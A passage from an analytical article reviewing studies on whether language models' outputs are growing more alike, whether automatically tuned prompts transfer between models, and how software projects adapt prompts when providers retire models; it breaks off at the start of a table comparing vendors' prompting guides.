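Over the same period, most models became more repetitive. The distance between responses from the same model changed significantly on 22 metrics and fell on 17 of them. This makes the increases in distance between models more convincing, because greater repetition would normally reduce that distance.

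For example, one metric scores how common the words in a response are, on a logarithmic scale. The average difference between two responses from the same model fell from 0.097 to 0.080, while the average for responses from different models rose from 0.138 to 0.183. These two averages would be about equal if all the models used common and rare words in the same way. The gap between them grew from 0.041 to 0.103, so the models' typical vocabulary moved apart.

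The newer models became more alike in some aspects of form, including whether they used lists, how many list items they wrote for a given length, and how often they started new paragraphs. List use was the feature that best matched human raters' judgments of whether two responses had a similar form. Differences in vocabulary and stock closings grew the most but had little connection with those judgments. A casual reader might therefore find the newer models' layouts more alike, even though the models are easier to tell apart by counting stock phrases.

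There are several reasons for caution about these results:

- **Few models.** Five models per year make only ten pairs, and one developer's decision can have a large effect. If none of the five used stock closings in 2024 and one always used them in 2026, the share of mismatched pairs would rise from zero to 40%, although four of the families hadn't changed. The researchers' significance tests account for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of models.
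- **Relative changes.** An increase of 169% could mean a rise from 10% of pairs to 27%. The size of a percentage change depends heavily on the starting value, so it doesn't show which difference matters most to users.
- **Overlapping metrics.** Several metrics measure related things, such as list use and list density. The count of 14 out of 21 is not 14 independent pieces of evidence.
- **Small models.** Most of the 15 models have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off reasoning in the models that offered it. Companies usually build products on much larger models, often with reasoning on. Qiu and colleagues say that larger proprietary systems may show different patterns.

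The last problem matters most for the popular view, because CodeRabbit complained about two leading commercial models and these data support that complaint only by analogy. None of the four studies tracked over several years how leading commercial models differ in length, vocabulary and stock phrases.

### Which aspects converge and which diverge

The table gives the changes in between-model differences. The percentages come from the 15 open models and cover 2024 to 2026.

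| Aspect | Source | Change over time | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist of open-ended responses | Qiu and colleagues | −10.0% | Converging |
| Gist of real-world queries' answers | Patel and colleagues | About 0.34 to just above 0.32 | Slightly converging |
| Uses for everyday objects | Patel and colleagues | About 0.50 to below 0.40 | Converging |
| Answers to benchmark questions | Qiao and colleagues | Correlation with date of −0.52 | Converging, but includes GPT-2 |
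| One-word choices | Parikh | Correlation of −0.12 after separating small models | No clear trend |
| Content matched by sentence | Qiu and colleagues | +9.6% | Diverging |
| Words in the same order | Qiu and colleagues | +3.2% | Slightly diverging |
| Whether responses use lists | Qiu and colleagues | −39.8% | Converging |
| Paragraphs per 100 words | Qiu and colleagues | −22.3% | Converging |
| Whether responses use headers | Qiu and colleagues | +8.0%, not significant | No clear trend |
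| Response length | Qiu and colleagues | +31.5% | Diverging |
| Range of vocabulary | Qiu and colleagues | +78.0% | Diverging |
| Stock openings | Qiu and colleagues | +85.1% | Diverging |
| Stock closings | Qiu and colleagues | +169.0% | Diverging |

Most of the apparent conflict between these findings comes from not separating content from form. The studies that report convergence measured the gist of responses or agreement on benchmark questions, while the growing differences between models are mostly in details, wording and manner.

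In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found that newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen. This seems to conflict with the finding that individual models repeat themselves more. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, K-pop and the Berlin Wall, with 200 different prompts for each topic. They then split the responses into individual factual claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated how many equally common claims would give the same diversity. GPT-5 scored highest among the models, at 2,621, but the top web search results scored at least 3,110.

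The two findings are compatible because the researchers varied different things. Qiu and colleagues repeated the same prompt, while Wright and colleagues changed the request each time, for example by asking for an essay and then for another kind of explanation. A model could write almost the same essay every time and still mention other facts when asked for a different format. Neither result shows whether two developers' models make the same claims, since Wright and colleagues measured the variety of each model's claims separately.

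### Why release dates don't identify the cause

Even a clear trend by date would not show that post-training caused it, because many other things also change between model generations. For example, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026), in *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, asked models to write opening paragraphs for New York Times articles, then used a detailed computer grammar of English to count the types of words and sentence structures. The newer models' writing was less varied than that of models from 2023, while the newspaper's own writing had hardly changed.

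But all the older models were base models, and all the newer ones had been through post-training. The older models continued an article from its headline and first three words, while the newer ones were told to act as a journalist and write a short paragraph. The difference could come from age, post-training, the prompt or some mixture of them. Gude and colleagues reasonably leave the effect of instruction training to future work, but parts of the paper treat it as the cause.

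The other studies avoid this problem but have similar ones. Pretraining data change from year to year, and developers train on one another's outputs in both pretraining and post-training. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their regression can't account for these hidden connections, and Qiu and colleagues say that no single factor explains their trends.

Reasoning settings can also affect how much models' answers differ. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off. Their average score was 1.54 bits with the default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off, so reasoning made their one-word answers more conventional. As more models reason by default, their answers can become more alike even if the models would still differ when answering directly.

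Qiao and colleagues also prove a theorem that shows why improvement alone could bring models together. Treat each developer as training its model towards some ideal distribution of responses. The average total variation distance between two finished models, A and B, is then at most

$$\eta+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_A\varepsilon_A}{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_B\varepsilon_B}{2}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the average distance between the two ideals, $\varepsilon$ measures how far each model falls short of its own ideal, and $\kappa$ limits how much more common a type of prompt can be in use than it was in training. Suppose $\eta$ is 0.3, both values of $\kappa$ are 2 and both values of $\varepsilon$ are 0.04. Then the limit is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7. If better training reduces both values of $\varepsilon$ to 0.01, the limit falls to 0.5, even though what the developers want has not changed.

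This is only an upper limit, so the actual distance may not fall when the limit does. Applying the limit to assistants also requires assuming that post-training aims at one well-defined distribution. Still, it shows that models can become more alike because each developer gets better at reaching its own target, and that they need not become identical if the targets differ.

Comparing models with the same pretraining gives better evidence about causes than comparing models by date. Parikh found such a pair in DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2, which both derive from the V3 base model. DeepSeek made V3-0324 by updating the post-training, and later developed V3.2 with continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. V3.2 scored 3.23 bits, the third highest of all the models, and gave the same answer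 all eight times in only seven categories.

Training after the original pretraining therefore moved V3.2 a long way from the common answers. Much of this was random variation rather than a new set of preferences, because when Parikh set the temperature to zero, the scores were closer, at 1.48 and 2.03. In his tests of Olmo 3.1 checkpoints, supervised fine-tuning instead brought the model much closer to the common answers. Later training can push a model towards other models or away from them, and a trend across many developers averages over training recipes that do both.

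## Whether a prompt tuned for one model works on another

The third claim in the popular view is that a prompt written for one model now loses more performance when it is moved to another than it used to. Researchers test this by tuning a prompt for one model, running it unchanged on others and comparing the scores. Embedding distances and header counts can't test it, because two models can write very differently and still do a task equally well with the same instructions.

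The tuning is usually automatic. A program runs the model on practice questions with a starting prompt, which can be as short as "Let's think step by step". A language model then rewrites the prompt, often after reading some of the questions the model got wrong. The program scores the new version, keeps it if it does better and repeats the process, sometimes hundreds of times. Prompts made this way probably fit one model more closely than most handwritten ones, so they are a fairly hard test of whether prompts carry over.

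### Two measures of transfer

A full test of transfer needs three prompts: the starting prompt $p_0$, a prompt $p_{\text{own}}$ tuned for the target model, and a prompt $p_{\text{other}}$ tuned for some other model. If $S(p)$ is the target model's score with prompt $p$, then

$$\text{carried gain}=S(p_{\text{other}})-S(p_0)$$

$$\text{portability gap}=S(p_{\text{own}})-S(p_{\text{other}})$$

The two quantities add up to $S(p_{\text{own}})-S(p_0)$, the gain from tuning a prompt on the target model itself. They split that gain into the part the target gets from using the other model's prompt and the part it gets only when the prompt is tuned on the target.

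A prompt can have a positive carried gain and still leave a large portability gap. Suppose a model scores 60 with the starting prompt, 70 with another model's prompt and 90 with its own. The other model's prompt improves on the starting one by 10 points, the carried gain, but tuning again would add another 20, the portability gap. It is fair to say both that the prompt transferred and that most of the benefit of tuning was lost.

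In *PMPO*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tuned a prompt for each of five models on a task called Navigate, then ran every prompt on every model. Each of Navigate's 250 questions lists movements and turns and asks whether they lead back to the starting point. The table gives the share of correct answers. Each column shows one target model's scores, with the score from the prompt tuned for it in bold.

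| Prompt tuned for | Qwen2.5 0.5B | DeepSeek 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | **0.580** | 0.612 | 0.708 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 0.568 | **0.772** | 0.792 | 0.948 | 0.948 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.464 | 0.700 | **0.800** | 0.896 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.852 | **0.960** | 0.972 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.860 | 0.956 | **0.980** |

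The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 0.960 with its own prompt and 0.896 with Llama's, a portability gap of 0.064, or 16 questions. It had scored 0.908 with the starting prompt, so Llama's prompt was slightly worse than no tuning, with a carried gain of −0.012. That difference is only three questions, and the starting score comes from a setup that also included a worked example, so it may not reflect a real effect. Qwen2.5 did much better with the DeepSeek model's prompt, scoring 0.948, a carried gain of 0.040 out of a possible 0.052.

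Llama scored 0.800 with its own prompt and 0.860 with the one tuned for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a portability gap of −0.060. This is an exception to Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that prompts consistently work best on the model they came from. It can happen because a model's "own" prompt is only the best one that the search found. In PMPO the model also writes the revisions to its prompt, so the larger Qwen may have written better instructions than Llama could. A portability gap therefore depends partly on how good the search was, and a weak search makes other models' prompts look more portable than they are.

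### Equally able models with a large gap

In *No Loss, No Gain*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) used their tuning method, GRACE, to write prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five difficult reasoning tasks, then ran those prompts on GPT-4.1. They also tuned prompts for GPT-4.1 directly, so both measures can be calculated for the same target. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy in percent.

| Task | Starting prompt | DeepSeek-V3's prompt | Own prompt | Carried gain | Portability gap |
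|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a shape from drawing commands | 43.00 | 52.00 | 94.50 | +9.00 | 42.50 |
| Classifying translation errors | 72.86 | 80.71 | 85.00 | +7.85 | 4.29 |
| Spotting sarcasm | 93.68 | 93.68 | 95.79 | 0.00 | 2.11 |
| Recommending films | 75.00 | 92.14 | 97.14 | +17.14 | 5.00 |
| Reasoning about beliefs | 87.00 | 82.50 | 96.50 | −4.50 | 14.00 |
| Average | 74.31 | 80.21 | 93.79 | +5.90 | 13.58 |

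With prompts tuned for DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 got on average about 30% of the gain that tuning its own prompts would have given. The share was 77% for film recommendations, 17% for shapes and zero for sarcasm. On the belief task, GPT-4.1 got 18 fewer of the 400 questions right with the DeepSeek prompt than with the starting prompt. The shapes task accounts for nearly two-thirds of the average portability gap, so a study without it would have found prompts much more portable.

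A difference in ability doesn't explain the gap. With the starting prompts, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 77.45 and GPT-4.1 averaged 74.31. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 77.93 with the starting prompts and 85.17 with the prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3. It gained slightly more from those prompts than GPT-4.1 did, but Shi and colleagues didn't tune prompts for Llama, so we don't know how much better it would do with its own.

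The tuning method also made a difference. Prompts tuned for DeepSeek-V3 with an older method, PromptAgent, raised GPT-4.1's average by only 2.43 points. Unlike PromptAgent, GRACE condenses the prompt after five failed revisions in a row, merging repeated instructions and replacing rules about particular cases with general ones. This might help prompts transfer. Shi and colleagues showed that condensing improves scores on the model the prompt is tuned for, but they did not compare transfer with and without it.

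### Chess puzzles

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tuned prompts for eight more recent models with six methods and scored them on 559 puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model found every move in the reference solution. Every search began with the sentence "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The methods that need a separate model to write revisions all used Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the model writing the prompts varied less than in PMPO.

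The researchers took the best prompt for each of seven models and ran it on the other seven models in the study. They didn't do this for the eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, because its best prompt was the starting sentence. Accuracy rose in 31 of the 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

These gains carried over from one model to another, but the 49 results are not fully independent because they came from only seven prompts. One of the seven came from Jev 1.13, an unusual model that chooses from the list of legal moves instead of writing text. Its prompt raised the scores of all seven other models by between 0.18 and 3.10 percentage points, or roughly one to 17 puzzles. In the 42 results from the other prompts, scores rose in 24, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The researchers also chose each prompt by its score on the same 559 puzzles that they used to measure transfer,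 which may slightly inflate the gains.

Jev's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.49% to 17.59%. The best method for tuning a prompt on DeepSeek itself averaged 16.28%, so the portability gap was about −1.3 points. Tuning improved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite the most, by 7.57 points with the best method, but the prompt tuned on it made five of the other seven models worse.

Jev's prompt may transfer well because Jev can't make formatting mistakes. The other models lose a puzzle if they write an illegal move or break the required format, so a search can raise their scores by preventing these errors. A search on Jev can raise its score only by improving its choice of moves, which is useful to any model. Lesort and colleagues don't test this explanation, and it is based on only one prompt.

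Several models had little to gain from tuning. None of the six methods raised GPT-5.6 Luna's average score, and none produced a statistically significant gain for GPT-4o Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Muse Spark 1.2. When a model's own tuned prompt is no better than the starting one, a prompt tuned for another model offers little benefit, but a bad one can still lower scores.

### Models that agree on answers but not on evidence

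In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) got a more negative result. They tuned a system prompt for each of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, then ran each prompt on the other ten models. They used 400 questions from ANLI, a test in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. Compared with the receiving model's starting prompt, the transferred prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points, and most of the individual changes were close to zero or negative.

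The starting prompts may partly explain why this result is worse than the chess one. The chess prompt was a single sentence, so almost any sensible advice might have helped, while the ANLI prompt already explained the task and the possible answers. The transferred prompts also had fairly little effect on the models' answers. On average, a model gave the same answer to 90.4% of questions with another model's prompt as with its starting prompt.

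The paper's main subject offers a possible explanation for poor transfer. Chlenski and colleagues wanted to know when a model that researchers can inspect is a good stand-in for one that they can't. They used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 true-or-false questions about short passages, and calculated each model's log-odds for each question:

$$\ell=\log\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}$$

They then removed one sentence of the input at a time and recorded how much the log-odds $\ell$ changed. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and "false" 0.2, its log-odds are $\log 4\approx 1.39$. If removing the second sentence makes the two answers equally likely, the log-odds fall to 0, a change of 1.39. Another model's log-odds might also start at 1.39 but barely change when the second sentence is removed, and fall to 0 only when the fifth is removed. Both models answer "true" with the same confidence,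 but their answers depend on different sentences.

For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the squared correlation, which is 1 if one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly and 0 if they don't help. The median was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences. Random variation between runs can't explain the lower median, because even the noisiest pair of models could have reached about 0.91.

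The two figures differ partly because they pool all the questions. Competent models lean towards "true" when the answer is true and towards "false" when it is false, which is enough to produce a high correlation in log-odds. Among questions whose answer is "true", the median correlations were 0.498 for log-odds and 0.428 for removed sentences. Among the rest, they were 0.407 and 0.429. The claim that models agree on answers more than on evidence is therefore only partly right. Whether the questions are pooled or separated, one model's dependence on each sentence explains less than half of the variation in another's.

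A prompt tuned for one model could transfer poorly to another because a tuned instruction often corrects something that one model does with its input. Suppose a model tends to overlook exceptions at the end of a passage, and an automated prompt search adds "Check the last sentence for exceptions." A second model that already gives that sentence enough weight wouldn't benefit, and might start to report exceptions that aren't there. Researchers could test this directly by checking whether prompts transfer better between models that depend on the same sentences in a passage.

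To measure whether models react alike to a new system prompt, Chlenski and colleagues gave all the models ten alternative prompts and recorded how the log-odds for each question shifted. The average squared correlation between two models' shifts was only 0.092. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 it was 0.095, although these two models' log-odds agreed at 0.840. If a prompt's effect on one model barely predicts its effect on another, a gain on the first is weak evidence of a gain on the second.

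The figures for the GPT models may be too low. OpenAI's service reports probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so some answers have no recorded probability. Across the six models the researchers could reach only through a service, between 13.5% and 51% of the answer scores on ANLI were missing, and they filled these in with a low value. When they tried something similar on BoolQ, the measured agreement between such models about removed sentences fell from 0.521 to 0.133. But the shifts of the Qwen models, which the researchers ran themselves and which had no missing values, were also nearly unrelated, at 0.030.

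More detailed prompts made the models' answers more alike. The average squared correlation between two models' log-odds was 0.385 with the starting prompt, 0.480 with the ten alternatives, and 0.479 when each model used the prompt tuned for it. Most of the increase came from the Qwen models and from pairs in different families. Some of the difference between two developers' models may therefore come from vague instructions that each model interprets differently.

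### What carries over

A prompt can contain several kinds of material, and they don't all transfer equally well.

**Knowledge about the task** is the part of a prompt most likely to work on another model. The Navigate prompt that Zhao and colleagues tuned for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 includes instructions to begin at the origin facing forward, process the commands one at a time, and update position and direction after each. This procedure is correct for any model. The prompt tuned for the 32-billion-parameter version also improved GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o on the task. Zhao and colleagues didn't tune prompts for those three models, so we don't know whether such prompts would have improved them more. The film task in the GRACE experiment may be similar, since advice to compare genre, theme and style is useful to any model that doesn't already do so.

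**Wording and format** transfer less reliably. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) summarizes three studies from 2024. Cao and colleagues found that agreement between models' rankings of the same prompts was only 0.238, where 1 means identical rankings. Sclar and colleagues found that a format's performance on one model was only weakly related to its performance on another. Voronov and colleagues found that the best templates did not transfer even between models of the same family. Choosing between a colon and a line break gives a model no information about the task, so any effect it has must depend on how that model learned to read prompts.

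The effect of worked examples seems to depend heavily on the model. In the chess study, one method only added puzzles that the model had already solved and left the instruction unchanged. This raised Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite's score from 26.30% to 32.38% but lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's from 31.72% to 23.20%. The two models received different examples, so this isn't a test of transfer, but it shows that adding examples can help one model and harm another. Flash Lite's best method produced prompts that were about 78% examples by length, and its transferred prompt almost certainly contained some. Jev's best method produced mostly written instructions. Jev's prompt transferred well and Flash Lite's transferred poorly, which fits the idea that instructions carry over better than examples, though two prompts can't establish it.

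*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) examines which parts of an example different models need. The models had to turn a request for a Python function into a logical formula, and the prompt contained a worked example of 1,749 characters. For each of six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, at two temperatures, a program repeatedly deleted pieces of the example and kept each deletion only if the model still gave the right formulas for two test cases.

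The program could delete 65.3% of the characters on average, ranging from 38.4% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to 87.3% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. It tended to keep the labels, the list of constraints and the formulas, and deleted most of the ordinary prose. Larger models generally needed less of the example, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 could do without about 68% of it, more than the larger Mistral.

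Alfageeh and colleagues also ran each model's shortened prompt on the others. Some models, which they call "universal encoders", produced shortened prompts that still worked on other models. Others, which they call "universal decoders", could use the shortened prompts of most other models. Whether a prompt transfers therefore depends on both the model that produced it and the model that runs it. The experiment used only one example and two test cases, so these labels may not hold for other tasks.

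The experiment also suggests why a long, repetitive prompt might be more portable than a short one. Suppose one model needs the first and second parts of an example, and another needs the second and third. The full example works for both, but a version trimmed for the first model fails on the other because it lacks the third part. GRACE's condensing step could still help, because it is meant to replace specific rules with general ones, while trimming for a single model keeps only what that model happens to need.

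### Does a gap in ability or a shared family matter?

Lesort and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts transferred well from small models to larger ones but less well in the other direction. In some of that work, a small model's prompt beat prompts tuned directly on the larger model. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that prompts transfer less well from large models to small ones, and suggest that small models struggle with long or complex instructions. In their table, the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0.584 with the largest model's prompt and 0.772 with its own.

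But the same table doesn't show a general difference between moving a prompt to a larger model and moving it to a smaller one. The portability gap averages 0.046 over the ten pairs in which the prompt came from a smaller model, and 0.049 over the ten in which it came from a larger one. The gap varies more with the target model, averaging 0.138 for the DeepSeek model, 0.032 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.019 for the largest one.

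The largest model scored at least 0.948 with every prompt, including one tuned for a model with a sixty-fourth as many parameters. Prompts look portable here because the task is easy for the model. The smallest model scored between 0.464 and 0.580 on yes-or-no questions, so no prompt helped it much. Transfer is easiest to measure between these extremes, where a good prompt can make a difference. GPT-4.1 was in that range on the shape task, with a score of 43%, and its portability gap there was the largest of all.

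The fourth claim in the popular view, that prompts transfer poorly because models have grown apart, implies that prompts should transfer well between similar models. The Navigate results offer a rough check, because three of the five models belong to the Qwen2.5 family. The average portability gap was 0.025 within the family and 0.057 for all other pairs, but excluding the DeepSeek model as a target brings the second figure down to 0.025 too. New prompts also had nearly unrelated effects on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Together with Voronov and colleagues' result for templates, these findings suggest that a shared developer or similar answers are not enough to make a prompt portable.

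Some models may also respond more than others to any new prompt. Chlenski and colleagues tested whether a prompt from a source model moves a target model's log-odds towards the source's. The correlation was 0.71 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and about zero for GPT-4o. They interpret a high correlation as a sign that a model is easy to steer towards others. But the measure is flawed because it correlates the difference between the two models' starting log-odds with the change in the target's log-odds, and both quantities subtract the target's starting value. If a new prompt made the target's unusual answers less extreme, the correlation would be positive whichever model the prompt came from.

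### Do prompts transfer less well than they used to?

Prompts could transfer poorly between models even before today's post-training methods. In 2022, Lu and colleagues varied the order of worked examples in prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, which had little or no post-training. Some orders gave excellent results and others were no better than guessing, and an order that worked well for one model did not reliably work for another.

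Later researchers kept finding the same problem. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* quotes Chen and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that a good prompt "binds to the nature of the LLM in question". Wang and colleagues called the loss in performance "model drifting" in 2025 and proposed PromptBridge, a method for adapting a prompt to a new model without retuning it from scratch. The problem has persisted, but these studies don't show whether it has grown, because they aren't comparable. They used different tasks, models and kinds of prompt, ranging from a change in the order of examples in 2022 to a two-page system prompt in 2026.

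None of the transfer experiments described here ran the same test on both base models and their post-trained versions, or on successive generations of models, so they can't show whether post-training has made prompts more or less portable.

Post-training may have made plain instructions more portable. Chlenski and colleagues gave 100 BoolQ questions to base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 and told them to answer only "true" or "false". The base models' median log-odds stayed near zero whether the right answer was true or false, even at 32 billion parameters. The post-trained models separated the two kinds of question, and larger ones did so more clearly. If base models hardly respond to an instruction, it can't usefully be portable between them. The comparison is somewhat unfair to base models, which usually do better with worked examples than with a bare request. Still, it suggests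 that post-training can make plain instructions work at least moderately well on many models, even if finely tuned prompts still suit one model best.

A proper test would tune a prompt for each of several developers' base models, using the same tasks, search method and number of attempts. It would run every prompt on every base model, then repeat the procedure with the post-trained versions. The base models would need prompts with worked examples, so the post-trained models should receive prompts of that kind as well as plain instructions. A test of change over time would repeat this with models from, say, 2024 and 2026.

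Even then, the answer could depend on the measure. Suppose an older model scores 50 with the starting prompt, 60 with a prompt tuned for another model and 70 with a prompt tuned for itself. A newer model scores 90, 91 and 94. The gap between the two tuned prompts has fallen from 10 points to 3, so by this measure prompts have become more portable. But the share of the gain from tuning that carries over from the other model's prompt has also fallen, from half to a quarter, so by this second measure prompts have become less portable.

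## What happens to prompts when products change models

Products often have to change models because the old model's developer retires it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined what open-source applications did when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google retired models. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for commits (saved changes to a project) that mentioned a retired model along with a word such as "migrate" or "replace".

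The search found 5,139 commits that matched an official retirement. Of these, 3,933 concerned a model or service that had already shut down, and 2,236 of those named the replacement. Kim's percentages refer to different groups:

| What the commit did | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a prompt, judging by keywords | 8% | 5,139 matched commits |
| Mentioned an evaluation or regression tests | 4.5% | 5,139 matched commits |
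| Changed a test file | 16% | 3,931 commits after retirement with retrievable files |
| Came after the shutdown date | 72% | 3,933 commits about retired models |
| Moved to another provider | 8% | 2,236 commits that named a replacement |
| Added a second provider | 16% | 2,236 commits that named a replacement |

Two researchers read a sample of 300 of these commits and agreed that only 62% were real moves away from a retired model. Many of the rest only updated documentation or lists of available models. After Kim corrected for this, the share that came after shutdown rose to 82%, and the share that moved to another provider fell to 7%.

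### Why an unchanged prompt may not have worked

The data can't show whether the other 92% of prompts worked on the new model. A keyword search misses any edit that the programmer didn't mention, and some applications store their prompts outside the project's code. Few developers seem to have checked the results. Many were repairing an application that had stopped working, and changing the model's name was often enough to stop the errors.

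Some applications had failed completely without anyone noticing. In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the software had hidden the error that the retired model's service returned. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If a total failure can go unnoticed, a prompt that works slightly less well on a new model probably can too.

Even a developer who measures accuracy can miss new failures. Suppose the old and new models both answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly, but the new one fails on 50 that the old one got right and succeeds on 50 that it got wrong. Accuracy is still 90%, but users who rely on the first 50 answers now get wrong ones. Kim cites work by Xu and Wu on such hidden failures.

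None of this shows that the old prompts did badly. Most applications also stayed with the same company, so their experience is weak evidence of whether prompts work on other companies' models. Poor portability might explain why so few switched, but so might prices, contracts or familiar software. Applications that reported a failure switched no more often than the rest.

Commits also don't record model changes that require no new code. Since 8 October 2026, for example, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores custom temperature settings, so a product that relied on a temperature of zero may give more varied answers without reporting an error.

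Short notice makes testing harder. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before shutting down the Claude models in the study, and an estimated 89% of moves away from them came after shutdown. The figure was 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. The comparison is imperfect because the Assistants API is a programming interface, and having to replace it with new code may have encouraged developers to plan ahead.

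### One migration step by step

Tursio sells software that lets people search business databases in ordinary English. Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Migration*, describe how the company moved its product from GPT-4-32k to newer OpenAI models. The first migration took a couple of months, about as long as the shortest notice periods in Kim's study. The method that came out of it reduced the time to a couple of weeks:

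1. The team fixes a set of 110 test questions based on real customer use. The hard ones leave part of the request implied, as in "List employees having more than 5 tasks over last two months".
2. It runs the old prompts on the new model, without editing them, to find out which questions fail.
3. It sorts the failures by type, such as invented column names or missing filters.
4. It edits the prompts behind those failures, using the developer's prompting guide.
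5. It retests until every question passes, then runs the product's older regression tests. Any new failures go into the test set, and the process starts again.

Tursio uses one of its prompts to extract filters, the conditions that determine which database rows to return. For "List the demographics details for males after 2009", the filters are a gender of "Male" and a registration date after 2009. A simplified version of the old prompt contained some examples and three short instructions: extract the filters, use underscores in column names, and don't put those names in quotation marks.

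On the product's existing tests, the old prompts passed 100% with GPT-4-32k, 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. Tripathi and colleagues don't state which edit fixed which failure, but the failures and the additions to the filter prompt match closely:

| Failure with the old prompts | Addition to the filter prompt |
|---|---|
| Output that Tursio's software couldn't read | A required format for the list of filters |
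| A remark such as "could not find" where the software expected data | An instruction to return an empty list if there are no filters |
| Confusion between column names and the values in them | An instruction to keep each value close to the wording of the question |
| Missing filters that the question only implied | Instructions to infer implied columns and consult the most similar question |

With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. Its portability gap was therefore 2 percentage points, much smaller than most of its gaps in the GRACE experiment. But the team had adjusted the old prompts until GPT-4-32k passed these tests and then adjusted the new ones until GPT-4.1 did, so neither 100% score measures how well the prompts would work on new questions.

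A small gap can still matter in a product that calls a model many times for each query. A Tursio query triggers 33 calls on average. If each call succeeded 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 33 would succeed for about 72% of queries.

Most of the additions are facts about what Tursio's software needs, which GPT-4-32k had apparently guessed correctly. They would probably help other companies' models too, as the correct field name would in the airline-booking example. Tripathi and colleagues didn't run the new prompts on the old model, which would have shown whether the prompts suited GPT-4.1 in particular or were just more complete.

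### A prompt that worked on other companies' models

Verint, which makes customer-service software, has reported moving a product from one company's model to another's. The product answers questions from a set of supplied documents and handles about 5.3 million chats a month. It had been using Claude 3 Haiku, and *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for a replacement.

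They first excluded models that failed internal checks on cost, privacy and other risks, then those that couldn't reliably produce XML, the tagged text format the product needs. They compared the remaining models with Claude 3 Haiku on correct answers, refusals and speed. Then they checked style, and edited the prompt only where it needed fixing. Last, they chose models that together covered all of Verint's regions.

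Because people could check only some of the answers, Casey and colleagues used a language model to grade the rest and corrected for its mistakes. If $c$ is the true share of correct answers, $t$ is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that it passes, then the overall pass rate $q$ is

$$q=tc+f(1-c),\qquad\text{so}\qquad c=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

On Verint's own test set, the best grader passed 90.5% of correct answers and 37.5% of wrong ones. A model with a pass rate of 80% would therefore be right about 80% of the time, but one with a pass rate of 85% would be right about 90% of the time, so the five-point difference in the automatic score would understate the real difference by almost half. Casey and colleagues use a Bayesian method that also accounts for uncertainty in the grader's pass rates for correct and wrong answers.

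Eleven models passed the internal checks. Two open OpenAI models then failed the XML requirement. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had similar trouble, but adding examples of correct output to the prompt quickly solved it. Apart from that change, all nine remaining models used the prompt that Verint had developed for Claude 3 Haiku. Six of them were clearly more accurate than Claude 3 Haiku on both Verint's questions and the public HotpotQA test. Verint chose Qwen3-32B as its main replacement.

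A higher score with an old prompt could mean that the new model is more capable, so Casey and colleagues also tried to improve the prompt for the new models. They reported detailed results for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite with five adapted prompts, two edited by hand and three produced by automatic tools. None was clearly better on both tests. The best automatic prompt raised accuracy on Verint's questions by about 8 points, but it raised the refusal rate from 2.1% to 7.5% and didn't improve accuracy on HotpotQA.

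This is the strongest practical evidence here that a prompt can work well on another company's model. It covers only one task, though, and a longer search might have found a better prompt for Nova. The difference between Qwen and the OpenAI models on XML also shows that format can determine whether a model is usable, however accurate its answers.

### Where the vendors' guides disagree

Developers publish prompting advice based on their experience with their own models. The table compares OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* with Anthropic's guide to recent Claude models and Google's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also covers other Gemini 3 models. Subagents are additional model instances that work on parts of a task.

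| | GPT-6 Astra | Recent Claude models | Gemini 3 models |
|---|---|---|---|
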